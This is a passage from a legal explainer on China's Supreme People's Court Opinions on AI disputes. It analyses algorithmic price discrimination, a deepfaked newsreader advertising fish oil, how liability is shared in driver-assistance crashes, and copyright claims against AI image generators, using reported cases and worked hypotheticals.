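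Wu could recover more by proving fraud, as Hu did. A higher price is not fraudulent in itself, but if the app's operator told Wu she was getting its "lowest member price" and knew this was false, she could claim the multiplier as well as the 120 yuan.

### What regulators already forbid

Regulators had banned unfair algorithmic pricing several times before the court issued the Opinions:

- **October 2020:** Jiao quotes tourism rules that forbid online travel companies to abuse data analysis to set unfair terms based on customers' past spending.
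- **March 2022:** The national rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect. They forbid unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits.
- **July 2024:** Regulations under the Consumer Rights Protection Law barred businesses from secretly charging different prices for the same thing on the same terms.
- **January 2026:** The market and internet regulators issued measures on platforms' own rules, which bar discriminatory pricing based on big data, as Cheng (2026) reports in *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) explains that loyal and high-spending users had often received the higher quotes.

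The July 2024 rule may be the most useful to a judge applying the Opinions, because it depends on whether the customer knew about the price difference. It easily permits a published student discount but not a hidden surcharge for regular customers.

Ten platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, also signed a pledge in 2021 not to exploit regular customers, but Wen and Zhu note that complaints kept appearing during the big November sales.

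A regulator can demand a company's records without first proving that a particular customer overpaid. It can also change prices for far more people than a lawsuit like Hu's, which won less than 5,000 yuan. In *价格法修改在即*, Wang Wenbo (2026) reports that the freight platform Huolala, under the market regulator's supervision, stopped using algorithms to push down haulage rates and cut its average commission from about 11 to 9 per cent. The regulator expects the changes to save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year.

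The regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Ctrip in January 2026, and it was still under way in July. Wang Xiaoye writes that it mainly concerns Ctrip's interference with hotels' prices but also touches on the treatment of regular customers. Wang prefers setting transparency rules in advance to bringing antitrust cases afterwards. Advance rules make sense for overcharges too small for anyone to sue over, although a fine does not compensate the people who paid them. The planned revision of the Price Law may not help those people much either, since the regulator has so far emphasised price wars and selling below cost.

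### The newsreader who never recommended fish oil

In February 2025 someone called Beijing's public hotline about a company selling "Guangzhou deep-sea fish oil" on a short-video platform. The company claimed this ordinary food could relieve dizziness, headaches, numb hands and feet, and weak limbs. Its videos showed a well-known presenter from the state broadcaster, CCTV, recommending the oil.

The company admitted that it had made the footage with AI. CCTV and the presenter both confirmed in writing that they had not authorised it, which saved investigators the cost and delay of a technical analysis. In June the market regulator in Haidian district fined the company 200,000 yuan. According to the casebook, the regulator treated the impersonation as deliberate but took into account that this was a first offence. The advertisements had run for less than a month and sold just over 900 items,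 and the company had removed them before the investigation began.

The fine went to the state. Under the Opinions, courts should support buyers who claim punitive damages for such a sale if it amounts to fraud. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) describes the rule in terms of livestreamed sales, but the Chinese phrase covers celebrity selling in general, so a recorded video should count too.

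Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of the Civil Code, a fake celebrity endorsement is fraud only if the seller deliberately states something false, or conceals something it has a duty to disclose, and so causes the buyer to make a mistaken decision. The fish-oil company knew that the presenter had never endorsed its product. A buyer would also need to show that the endorsement influenced the purchase, preferably with a saved copy of the video and an order placed soon afterwards. The quality of the oil would be a weak defence, because the buyer was deceived about who had recommended it.

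The buyer would have a weaker claim if the video was an obvious joke, or if a prominent label made clear that the presenter was artificial and the celebrity had not endorsed the oil. A small "AI-generated" mark might not be enough, since a celebrity could license a digital double for a real advertisement. Someone who recognises the fake and buys the oil only to claim damages has not been deceived. Fraud can also be hard to prove, because Chinese courts require evidence that excludes reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

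### What a buyer can recover

Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law adds three times the purchase price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. If a buyer returns the oil and gets a refund, the sums are:

| Purchase | Refund | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle at 120 yuan | 120 | 500, because three times the price is only 360 | 620 |
| Five bottles at 120 yuan each | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |

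The minimum matters for cheap goods. If 900 people had each bought one bottle and proved fraud, the company would have owed at least 450,000 yuan in punitive damages, more than twice its fine. But few buyers are likely to sue over a bottle of fish oil, so the company would probably pay much less.

The Food Safety Law allows a larger award, ten times the price, when food fails safety standards. A fake presenter does not make the oil unsafe, so buyers seeking this award would need separate evidence that the oil fails those standards.

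### Seller, streamer and platform

The seller is the obvious defendant, because it is liable to the buyer for the false claim even if an employee made the video or an agency produced the advertisement. The presenter whose face and voice were copied is not liable for an endorsement they never gave, and has a separate claim over the copying.

A streamer who sells someone else's goods may also be liable. Under a 2022 judicial interpretation on online shopping, the operator of a livestream must make clear that it is not the seller and identify who is; otherwise, the buyer can treat it as the seller. Under the Advertising Law, those who produce or publish a false advertisement for a product that affects life and health share liability with the advertiser for the harm it causes, even if they did not know the advertisement was false. Fish oil advertised as a treatment for numb limbs may well count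 as such a product.

These duties also apply when the host is artificial. The new measures on livestream selling cover digital hosts and other AI-generated content, according to a January 2026 digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

The platform is usually liable only if it has failed in one of its own duties. It must give the buyer the seller's real name, address and working contact details, and must compensate the buyer itself if it cannot. Consumer law also has its own red-flag rule, which makes a platform jointly liable for a fraud that it should have noticed and stopped. A platform that leaves the video up for a week after a complaint from CCTV would clearly have a weak defence. If nobody had complained, the buyer could still argue that the platform should have noticed a famous newsreader selling miracle oil, but a court may be reluctant to assume that its staff had seen one video among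 millions.

Competitors can also sue. Two days after issuing the Opinions, the court published nine model cases on unfair competition. In one, a livestream seller doctored footage of a rival's sales broadcast to create a false promotional connection with its own goods, then posted it. The court treated this as false advertising. A rival has more money at stake than a consumer who bought one bottle of fish oil, and may have better evidence of how the seller operates.

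Buyers are less likely to succeed against the company that supplied the AI tool. The notice procedure in Article 7 covers personality rights, so the newsreader can use it but buyers cannot. Buyers would have to prove under Article 3 that the company itself was careless, for example by offering a ready-made template of the newsreader's face.

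## Crashes involving driver assistance and self-driving cars

The Opinions keep no-fault liability for defective AI built into physical goods. A pedestrian hit by a car with defective sensors therefore has a simpler claim against the carmaker than a shopper fooled by an AI clone of a newsreader has against the company behind the AI tool. The Opinions also confirm that an injured person can sue the driver and the carmaker together when a driver's mistake and a defective driver-assistance system both contribute to a crash.

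### Who is driving at each level

Chinese standards, like international ones, divide vehicle automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes in an emergency | Drive | The person |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, with some help | The person |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the system | The person |
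| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over within seconds when asked | The system, until the person takes over |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing in those conditions | The system |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing | The system |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. Zhang Ning, who runs the robotaxi business of the self-driving company Pony.ai, told National Business Daily that carmakers should not use the term "autonomous driving" for anything below Level 3. A compulsory national standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines them as helping with steering and speed under specified conditions while the driver continuously watches the traffic and controls the car.

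At Level 3, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to intervene within a few seconds of an alarm, according to All About Industries. The first permits for trial operation date from December 2025 and covered two Level 3 models (Caixin, 2026). The industry ministry published a draft safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 in February 2026, and Yicai listed the final version among the main news of early August.

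The human driver's duty is clear up to Level 2. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published five guiding cases on road crimes. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) explains that drivers remain fully responsible for driving safely after they switch on assistance. Others can still owe compensation after a crash.

### One crash and 1.2 million yuan

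Suppose Gao is reading messages on his phone while driving through Hefei at 60 km/h in February 2027 with a Level 2 system switched on. Tang steps onto a marked crossing with the light in her favour. She is carrying a large umbrella, and the car's software fails to classify her as a pedestrian, so the car does not brake, and Gao looks up too late to stop it.

Tang survives with a permanent disability. Her losses total 1.2 million yuan (about $170,000): 218,000 yuan in medical bills, 980,000 yuan in disability compensation, care and lost earnings, and 2,000 yuan in damaged belongings.

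According to Yicai, the drafters' "understanding and application" article tells judges to use the existing law on traffic accidents and defective products until the legislature makes special rules for cars with driver assistance or self-driving systems. Judges should first determine each party's responsibility for the accident, then use the cause to decide who on the car's side should finally pay.

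1. **Compulsory insurance.** Every car must have it. The policy pays up to 18,000 yuan for medical costs, 180,000 for death or disability and 2,000 for property. Tang reaches all three limits and receives 200,000 yuan, which leaves a loss of 1 million.
2. **Traffic liability.** Under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the car's side owes the whole remainder because Tang did nothing wrong. If she had crossed against the light and the judge had put 30 per cent of the blame on her, it would owe 700,000 yuan.
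3. **The cause of the crash.** The judge finds that Tang would have been unhurt if Gao had been watching or if the software had recognised her. The judge assigns 60 per cent to Gao, who owes 600,000 yuan, and 40 per cent to the carmaker, which owes 400,000.
4. **Voluntary insurance.** Gao has bought extra cover of 300,000 yuan. His insurer pays that much of his share, and he owes the other 300,000 himself.

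Tang can claim the carmaker's share from the dealer instead, because the Civil Code lets the victim of a defective product claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. The dealer can then recover the money from the carmaker if the carmaker caused the defect.

The 60/40 split is the least predictable part of the calculation. A judge would probably ask how long Gao had been looking at his phone, whether the car had warned him, and how basic the software's failure was. Failing to detect an adult on a lit crossing is worse than failing to detect a child who runs out from behind a bus. But two judges could agree on these points and still divide the blame differently.

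### Separate shares or joint liability

The vehicle provision refers courts to Article 1172 of the Civil Code "and other provisions". Article 1172 applies when several people act separately and cause the same harm. Each pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares.

Under joint liability, Tang could collect the full 1 million yuan from either defendant, and a defendant who paid more than their share would have to recover the excess from the other. Article 1171 imposes joint liability when each separate act was enough by itself to cause all the harm. That is hard to argue here, because either an attentive driver or working software would have prevented the crash.

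If everyone can pay, Tang recovers 1.2 million yuan either way. The difference appears when someone cannot.

| Basis of liability | Gao has no money beyond his insurance | The carmaker is bankrupt and no dealer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1172, shares of 60 and 40 per cent | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Article 1172, equal shares | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Joint liability | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000, if Gao can pay it all |

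The table includes the 200,000 yuan from compulsory insurance. In the top row, Tang loses 300,000 yuan because Gao is poor, even if the carmaker is very rich.

The drafters say that suing both defendants helps victims obtain prompt and full relief, especially when the driver cannot pay and the insurance is too small. If Tang could sue only Gao and he had no money, she would receive 500,000 yuan from the two insurance policies. Suing the carmaker as well would bring her another 400,000. But she would be fully compensated only if both defendants could pay.

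CCTV News and its guest Shen Weixing call the arrangement "shared between human and machine", though the company that made or sold the machine pays the machine's share. Fang thinks it compensates victims reasonably without overburdening the industry. I put more weight on the missing 300,000 yuan, because Tang has to bear that loss alone, while a carmaker could spread it over thousands of sales.

Traffic law may give Tang another way to avoid the loss. Article 76 makes the car's side liable for everything that compulsory insurance does not cover, so she could sue only Gao and claim the full million yuan. If the judge agreed, it would be up to Gao to recover 400,000 yuan from the carmaker. This would suit a victim hit by a driver with a large insurance policy, because she would not have to prove a defect. Gao would reply that Article 1172 limits him to his own share. The drafters' order of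 steps gives Tang some support, but the vehicle provision directly covers only victims who sue both the driver and the carmaker.

The carmaker's share also depends on whether the judge subtracts insurance before or after dividing the damages. If the judge divided the full 1.2 million yuan first, the carmaker would owe 480,000 yuan instead of 400,000. The compulsory policy would then reduce only Gao's share, which is arguably fairer, since the policy covers his car and the carmaker paid nothing towards it. Article 1172 does not specify which method to use.

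### When an AI system counts as a product

According to the court's release, the Opinions clarify the definition of AI products and the test for defects in them. Sun describes these products as AI built into a physical object, such as a self-driving car, that acts directly on people's bodies and property. A robot that lifts hospital patients would fit this description, but a chatbot that writes a letter for them would not.

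Sun explains that generative services stay under fault liability because information usually causes physical harm only if someone acts on it, which is much the same reason the Hangzhou Internet Court gave.

The distinction is less convincing when software controls equipment remotely. An online AI system that sets a factory oven too high can start a fire without anyone reading or believing its output. The law article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argues that courts should separate products from services by type rather than by physical form, and that even the information an AI system generates can be a product. Under that approach, the oven software might qualify as a product even though the oven's owner never bought a physical object containing it.

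For AI products, Sun names three things that judges should consider when looking for a defect:

- **Nature and purpose.** Gao's system is meant for city streets, so recognising pedestrians is one of its main jobs. The same failure would matter less in a system that works only on motorways.
- **Capacity to learn.** A system that changes with new data may behave differently from the version its maker tested. The maker should therefore have a way of checking the changes.
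- **The user's control.** Gao could have braked at any time, which helps the carmaker. A passenger in a robotaxi has no such control, so the car itself has to be safer.

These considerations add detail to the older test in Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, which defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property and also refers to national and industry safety standards (Huang Chenchen, 2020). Huang complained that China had no complete set of safety standards for AI products. GB 47955 now fills part of that gap for driver assistance. It should be easy to prove a car defective if it fails the standard, but a car that passes may still be unreasonably dangerous in a situation the standard does not test.

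### Proving the defect

Even under no-fault liability, Tang has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause her injuries, which the collision alone does not show.

Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a case from Taizhou, Jiangsu province, about an automatic emergency braking system that could not detect certain targets in some situations. The user manual clearly warned buyers of this. The Taizhou Intermediate People's Court held that a technical limit the maker had clearly disclosed was not an unreasonable danger, so the product was not defective. Dai and colleagues contrast this with a claim in which the court found an electric vehicle defective.

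The Taizhou ruling makes sense for a buyer, who can read the manual and drive accordingly. It is less persuasive against Tang, who never saw the manual and did not choose the car. The carmaker can argue that its warning protects pedestrians by telling drivers to stay alert. But if a warning were always enough, a carmaker could put a system with poor pedestrian detection on city streets and avoid liability by disclosing the weakness deep in the manual.

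Tang also needs the car's data, which the carmaker probably controls. Under the vehicle provision, a court can require makers, sellers or operators to supply true and complete records of driver-assistance or self-driving events, within the limits of what the case needs. She should ask for:

- the times when the system switched on and off
- the objects it detected in the last 30 seconds
- every warning it gave Gao, and his response
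- the steering and braking commands
- the software version in use

A refusal without good reason would count against the company, as in Wu's dispute over hotel prices. Tang will still need an expert, because a record of "unclassified object, 31 metres" does not show whether better software would have recognised her. The carmaker's engineers will have their own explanation and far more experience with the system.

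Ji Xuehong, who researches the car industry at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. Ji said this need not hurt carmakers, since their data can also show that a driver failed to take over or used the system where it was not meant to work. The provision does less than Ji proposes, because it gives the court access to records but still leaves Tang to prove the defect.

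The records are especially important when a system switches itself off just before impact. The newspaper reports that this has been common in recent crashes, with the system alerting the driver to take over about a second before the collision. At 60 km/h, Gao's car travels almost 17 metres in a second, and few people can look up from a phone, understand the danger and brake in that time.

The newspaper suggests that the Opinions may stop carmakers from using a late switch-off to shift blame to drivers. The Opinions should at least make the tactic less useful. Gao had to watch the road whether the system was on or off, so the switch-off hardly affects his fault. The case against the carmaker depends on what the software did in the seconds before the switch-off, and a system that returns control too late for any driver to react may be defective for that reason alone.

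Gao can bring his own claim for the damage to his car. Under a judicial interpretation of September 2024, discussed in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), compensation for a defective product covers damage to the product itself as well as to other property. A judge would reduce Gao's award because he was reading his phone.

### Updates and defects nobody could have found

Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, a producer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that the science and technology of that time could not have revealed the defect.

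The second defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than cars that receive new software every month. Suppose Gao bought his car in 2025, when it recognised people with umbrellas well, and an update in January 2027 made it worse at this. Read literally, the law lets the carmaker argue that the car had no defect when it went on sale. The better answer is that the carmaker put the new software into circulation in January 2027, and a court should judge the car as it was after the update. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* also argues that this defence has to take account of updates and self-learning.

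If Gao had ignored a January update that fixed the problem, the carmaker would have a much better case. The judge would want to know whether the carmaker had told him in the update notice that the old version could miss pedestrians, or had only promised "improved performance".

The defence of an undiscoverable defect could cause more trouble. Nobody can predict everything a neural network will do, so a carmaker could call almost any failure unforeseeable. If courts accepted this, no-fault liability for AI products would mean little. A judge should instead ask whether reasonable testing could have found this type of failure. Engineers know that unusual shapes can confuse image-recognition software, and umbrellas are common in Hefei, so the defence should fail against Tang.

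The law article would limit the defence according to how risky the AI system is, and would require producers to keep monitoring their products after sale. Article 1206 of the Civil Code already requires a producer that discovers a defect after sale to stop selling the product, warn users or recall it. A producer that acts too slowly is liable for the additional harm. Huang argues that companies that control their products through servers should also have to disable or repair them remotely.

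The carmaker could therefore owe much more than its 40 per cent if internal records show that it knew of ten similar failures and left the system running. Tang can then seek punitive damages under Article 1207, which covers producers that knowingly sell defective products, or fail to take effective remedial measures, and so cause death or serious damage to health.

### When the car is driving itself

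The Opinions apply traffic liability law to crashes involving either driver assistance or self-driving cars, then product liability law if the car is defective. The rule on dividing liability between driver and carmaker covers only cars with driver assistance.

Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that this is mainly because a self-driving car has no driver whose fault the court could weigh against the defect. Zhang does not rule out liability for the people inside, who might have a duty to supervise the car. But almost no self-driving cars were on the road outside tests and demonstration projects, so the court had little experience to draw on.

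Suppose a Level 4 robotaxi, rather than Gao's car, hits Tang. Compulsory insurance again pays 200,000 yuan. The company running the taxi should then owe her the remaining million under traffic law, because she was not at fault. She does not need to prove a defect unless the company cannot pay. If the taxi was defective, the company can claim against the carmaker, and the company has better access to the data than she does. Tang is probably better off than she was with Gao, even though nobody was driving.

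Liability is harder to assign when a privately owned Level 3 car crashes. The owner may be answering an email while the system drives on a motorway, as the car's design allows. If the car then hits someone, traffic law may still require the owner to pay first, and the owner would have to prove a defect to recover the money from the carmaker. That seems unfair to someone who used the car as its maker intended. If the owner ignored an alarm, a judge would have to decide whether to divide liability as in Gao's case, although the rule does not mention self-driving cars.

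A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law may settle part of this. The legislature's standing committee began reviewing it on 25 August 2026. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that carmakers or importers would be responsible for their vehicles' traffic violations in self-driving mode. The ordinary rules would apply to cars with only driver assistance and to self-driving cars with the function switched off.

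If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits someone, the draft makes the carmaker answer to the police for the traffic violation, but this does not by itself decide who must compensate the victim. The rule would still help the victim, because a carmaker held responsible for running the light would find it hard to blame the passenger.

### Selling Level 2 as something more

Gao may say that he looked at his phone because the carmaker had told him he could. Carmakers have advertised Level 2 systems with phrases such as "high-level smart driving" and "quasi-L3", which suggest more automation than the cars have. According to Caixin, the government banned such ambiguous terms in August 2025.

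Under the Opinions, consumers can sue makers and sellers for false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation, intelligence, performance or uses. The claim must have harmed their lawful rights, but it need not have led to a crash.

Suppose Gao paid 200,000 yuan for the car, including 20,000 for a driver-assistance package that the dealer described as "hands-free in the city". If the dealer knew this was false and Gao relied on it, Gao can claim fraud. He could return the car for a refund and seek punitive damages of three times the price, or 600,000 yuan. A judge might decide that the lie concerned only the package, which would reduce the punitive damages to 60,000 yuan. If the dealer was merely careless, Gao could recover only his actual loss.

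Tang cannot use the consumer claim because she did not buy the car, but the advertisement may still help her. It weakens any defence based on the manual, which warns drivers to keep both hands on the wheel, because the carmaker advertised hands-free driving. The judge could also raise the carmaker's share above 40 per cent because of the advertisement, which would help Tang a lot if Gao had no money.

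It should not excuse Gao altogether, because he had a driving licence and reading a phone at 60 km/h is dangerous regardless of what the brochure promised. The draft traffic law would also require makers of self-driving cars to state truthfully the conditions in which the system works, and forbid advertising that contradicts them.

### Asleep in the passenger seat

In September 2025 a man surnamed Wang switched on his car's Level 2 driver-assistance system after drinking. He had fitted an add-on device, which sellers call a "smart-driving wonder tool", to stop the car from detecting that nobody was paying attention. He then lay down in the passenger seat and slept. The car drove for 20 minutes before it stopped and blocked the road, but nobody was hurt.

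The court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one month and 15 days of criminal detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court made the case Guiding Case No. 271. Under its rule, an assistance system cannot replace the human driver, so Wang still counted as the driver even though he was asleep and not in the driver's seat.

Article 20 of the Opinions covers the related case of a driver who switches on driver assistance, uses a privately fitted device to evade monitoring and causes an accident. People's Court Daily reports that such a driver faces prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. Article 20 creates no new offence, as Finder points out, so prosecutors have to use an existing one.

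This was easy in Wang's case because drunk driving is a crime even without an accident. If Gao had used the same device while sober, prosecutors would probably have to charge him with causing a traffic accident. When a crash seriously injures one person and kills nobody, that offence normally requires an aggravating factor, such as knowingly driving a car whose safety equipment does not work. Prosecutors could argue that disabling the driver monitoring meets this requirement.

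Tang would also be worse off if Gao had been drunk. Voluntary policies normally exclude drunk driving, so Gao's extra 300,000 yuan of cover would not apply. If he had no money of his own and the shares stayed the same, she would receive 600,000 yuan, half her loss.

A sober driver who uses the device and sleeps all the way home without hitting anyone is harder to prosecute, because the offence of dangerous driving covers drunk driving, racing and a few other kinds of conduct, but not sleeping at the wheel.

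## AI output that copies a protected work

Tang needed the carmaker's records to explain why its software missed her. A copyright owner has a similar problem when an AI system produces a picture that looks like the owner's work, because only the developer knows how it trained the model. Under Article 12 of the Opinions, once the owner has shown that the system produced the picture and that the two works are substantially similar, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and model. The article also sets out what judges should consider when they divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. In 2024, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou dealt with both issues in lawsuits over Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television.

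### Two lawsuits over one superhero

Shanghai Xinchuanhua, which holds rights to Ultraman in China, brought both cases. In Guangzhou it sued the operator of a website that offered AI chat and image generation. When users entered prompts about Ultraman, the site produced pictures substantially similar to the protected character (Ran, Huang and colleagues, *China GenAI Litigation Update*, 2026). According to press reports at the time, the operator had bought access to another company's model rather than training its own, and charged users for membership.

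The Guangzhou Internet Court found that the pictures copied or adapted protected features of Ultraman, and held the operator liable for infringement on that basis alone. It considered fault only when deciding damages. According to the press reports, the site fell short of China's interim rules on generative AI in three ways: it had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

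The court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), although Xinchuanhua had asked for 300,000. The operator also had to block prompts until ordinary requests related to Ultraman no longer produced infringing pictures. A filter for the word "Ultraman" would not be enough, because the series has many heroes with their own names. Xinchuanhua also wanted the operator to delete Ultraman from the training data, but the court refused because the operator had not trained the model.

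The Hangzhou defendant, Shuimu Intelligent, ran a platform where users could train small add-ons to a large image model using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An add-on steers the model toward a particular subject without changing the model itself, and a few dozen pictures can be enough to train one. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained add-ons that could generate the character. Xinchuanhua presented no evidence that Shuimu Intelligent had used Ultraman pictures to train the underlying model.

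The Hangzhou court found that Shuimu had not infringed directly, because its users had uploaded the pictures, written the prompts and shared the results. It then considered whether Shuimu had contributed to their infringement. The judges accepted that a provider cannot fully control what users enter or what a model generates, and has no general duty to check everything in advance. A provider is liable only if it is at fault for specific infringing acts.

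The court considered the type of service, how famous the work was, how obvious the infringement was, how widely AI could spread it, how the platform made money, and whether the platform had taken reasonable precautions. It concluded that Shuimu had not taken reasonable care. According to press reports, Shuimu had to pay 30,000 yuan, and the appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

Xinchuanhua had also asked the court to make Shuimu delete all Ultraman content. Ran and colleagues report that the judges thought this went too far, because users might keep a picture for study or enjoyment without publishing it, and some might have a licence.

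### Why the two courts reasoned differently

In the Guangzhou case, users typed a request and the system supplied the character's appearance, so the court naturally treated the company as the maker of the infringing pictures. In Hangzhou, users supplied the pictures and did the training, so the court understandably treated the company as a business that had helped them infringe.

Ran and colleagues describe the Guangzhou ruling as a possible example of strict liability and the Hangzhou ruling as fault-based. The rulings differ less on damages, because the Guangzhou court considered fault before awarding any. Chinese copyright law generally lets an owner stop an infringement without proving fault, but requires fault for damages. The Beijing Internet Court made a similar distinction in Yin's voice case, where a platform that was not at fault had to apologise but owed no damages.

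The two approaches still lead to different results for a careful provider. Suppose a website has good filters, but one unusual prompt gets past them and produces Ultraman. The provider has infringed under the Guangzhou approach, though it may not have to pay, but it probably has not infringed under the Hangzhou approach.

Article 12 is closer to the Hangzhou ruling. At the press conference on the Opinions, Li Jian of the Third Civil Division said that judges should use the listed factors to decide whether each party was at fault and how seriously, then divide responsibility reasonably. His explanation does not prevent a judge from ordering a provider that was not at fault to stop generating a character. Such an order seems a sensible compromise, since a filter usually costs the provider little and the owner should not have to tolerate the copying.

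### Applying the factors to Ultraman

Liu reports Li's basic rule that no one escapes responsibility just because AI generated the infringing content. Responsibility should match each party's control over the system and its duty of care. The Ultraman facts fit the factors in Article 12 as follows.

| Factor | Guangzhou | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | Chat and image generation for the public | A platform for training and sharing image models |
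| Source of the training data | Unknown data behind another company's model | Ultraman pictures that users uploaded |
| Part in the output | The system drew the character from a text prompt | Users trained the add-ons and wrote the prompts |
| Safeguards | No complaints channel, warning or label | Too little care with a famous character |
| Profit | Paid membership | A commercial platform with an incentive to attract users |

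Li's list includes who "fed" the data to the model, so control over the data matters. Li Zonghui, a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, likewise told Shanghai Securities News in November 2026 that the source of training data is an important criterion for infringement. In the Hangzhou case, this factor counts against the users, who would probably bear more of the blame under Article 12. But it does not clear Shuimu, which provided the training tools and could see what people were sharing.

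The model's developer had the most control but was not a party to the Guangzhou case. The website could filter prompts and check finished pictures, but only the developer could retrain the model or change its data. If Xinchuanhua brought the same case today, it would have good reason to sue the developer too. The website would still be liable for its own carelessness, but a judge could reasonably order the developer to pay more.

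Whether a safeguard is adequate depends partly on the work. A provider can easily block Ultraman's name and compare finished pictures with the best-known versions of the character, but it can't do the same for the work of every illustrator in China. Famous characters will therefore get better protection than obscure ones, at least until the owner of an obscure character complains. That owner would rely on the Civil Code's notice rule, since Article 7 of the Opinions does not cover copyright.

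Profit affects how much care a judge can expect from a provider. A platform that rewards users for uploading popular models has good reason to check why those models are popular. A developer that gives its software away has less control over it and earns less from it, and may qualify for the separate open-source exemption.

Li did not say how much each factor counts, or whether "dividing" responsibility means making each party liable only for its own share. If it does, an owner could be unable to recover the users' share if they are anonymous or have no money, much as Tang could lose Gao's. Under the ordinary rule, anyone who helps another person infringe is jointly liable for the whole loss. That rule let Xinchuanhua recover from Shuimu in Hangzhou without finding the users, so it would be a pity if Article 12 weakened it.

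The awards were small. When neither the owner's loss nor the infringer's profit is clear, the Copyright Law lets a judge award between 500 and 5 million yuan, and a few test pictures are weak evidence of a large loss. Later claims may be much larger, since film companies and other owners have more to lose from a popular video generator than from a minor website. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 already faced infringement complaints from several parties in February 2026, according to Merits & Tree.

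### Who has to prove what

Suppose Luo writes picture books about a fox in a yellow raincoat who carries a paper lantern. In January 2027 a reader sends her an image of a very similar fox, made with a commercial image generator. Luo sues the company that developed the model and runs the service.

In an ordinary Chinese copyright case, Luo would have to show that the defendant had access to her work and that the new work is substantially similar. Access matters because someone who invents the same fox independently has not copied it. For an AI model, access depends largely on the training data, which Luo cannot inspect. Under Article 12, she can start with facts she can prove.

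**The system produced the picture.** To prove this, Luo should record her screen while she enters the prompt, showing the account, the date and the result. She should also keep the original file, because a screenshot would lose its metadata. According to the law firm Han Kun, labelling rules in force since September 2025 require providers to embed their name or code and a content number in that metadata.

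Outputs vary, so Luo should enter the prompt many times. If the fox appears in eight pictures out of twenty, the developer will find it hard to call the resemblance an accident. She should use a short prompt and not upload her own drawings, because otherwise the developer will say she supplied the fox herself.

**The two works are substantially similar.** Copyright does not protect a style, so Luo cannot object to another fox just because it is painted in watercolour. Han Kun notes that AI output may still infringe if it closely follows the original expression, arrangement or core elements of an earlier work. Luo should point to the particular face, proportions, coat and lantern that make her fox recognisable.

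**The developer must then support its denial.** According to Beijing Youth Daily, Li said the developer must provide evidence of where the training data came from, how the training was done and how the model operates, along with scientific theory "when necessary". Yicai's summary of the provision is stricter. It says courts should order developers to produce all of this, including the scientific theory, and omits "when necessary".

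The theory could matter if the developer says that its model generated the fox without Luo's in its training data. An expert might explain that foxes, raincoats and lanterns are common in children's pictures and that the prompt included all three. This explanation would be more convincing if other models, trained on different data, produced similar foxes, and much less convincing if the prompt was only "storybook fox" and the lantern had Luo's unusual pattern.

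### The records a developer needs

A developer that starts looking for evidence after Luo sues may be too late. It would need:

- a list of its data sources, with the dates of collection and any licences
- a searchable copy of the training data for each version of the model, or at least a reliable way to identify what was in it
- logs of filtering, training and later adjustments
- for the disputed picture, the prompt, the model version, and any reference image or web page that the system used
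- the results of tests for outputs that reproduce existing works

Providers should already have the first item. Han Kun advises that those covered by the interim rules on generative AI must keep a ledger of data sources that records each source's legality and who owns its intellectual property.

Even a full ledger may not be enough to rebut Luo's claim, because the developer could have collected shop listings with pictures of her covers, or drawings posted by readers, without ever buying or scanning her books. The developer would need to search the images themselves, not just the titles. If a thorough search found nothing, it should probably win.

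If the search finds forty pages from Luo's books, the developer can no longer deny having had access to them. Coincidence would be a poor explanation for the output, though the finding would not settle whether the training itself was unlawful, because the Opinions leave that question open. Luo would still need to show fault to get damages. On that point, a developer that had tested for copying and blocked what it found would have a stronger defense than one that had never tested.

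Li did not say what happens if the developer has no records. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, a party that cannot prove a fact it relies on bears the consequences. If the developer has records but refuses to hand them over, the refusal would count against it, as in Wu's dispute over hotel prices. In either case Luo should win on access. Luo had no means of preserving the dataset, though this result may seem harsh on a developer that deleted an old one in good faith to save storage costs.

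Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this disclosure duty is the most groundbreaking part of the provision and in effect lets courts see through the AI "black box". Luo gets more from it than Wu gets from the Opinions. But she gets the disclosure only after she has found a similar picture, so she cannot use Article 12 to find out whether a developer has trained on her books if its model has never produced anything like them.

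The duty also falls on developers, at least according to Li and Yicai. The Guangzhou website could not have produced training records because it had none. If Luo sued a similar business, she would need to bring the developer into the case, which could be difficult if the developer was abroad. A provider can protect itself with a contract that requires its supplier to keep training records and hand them over in a lawsuit.

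A Shuimu user who trains a LoRA add-on is arguably also a developer, which raises a different difficulty. The relevant records would then be the pictures that the user uploaded, which would do little to help the defence in an Ultraman case.

### Trade secrets

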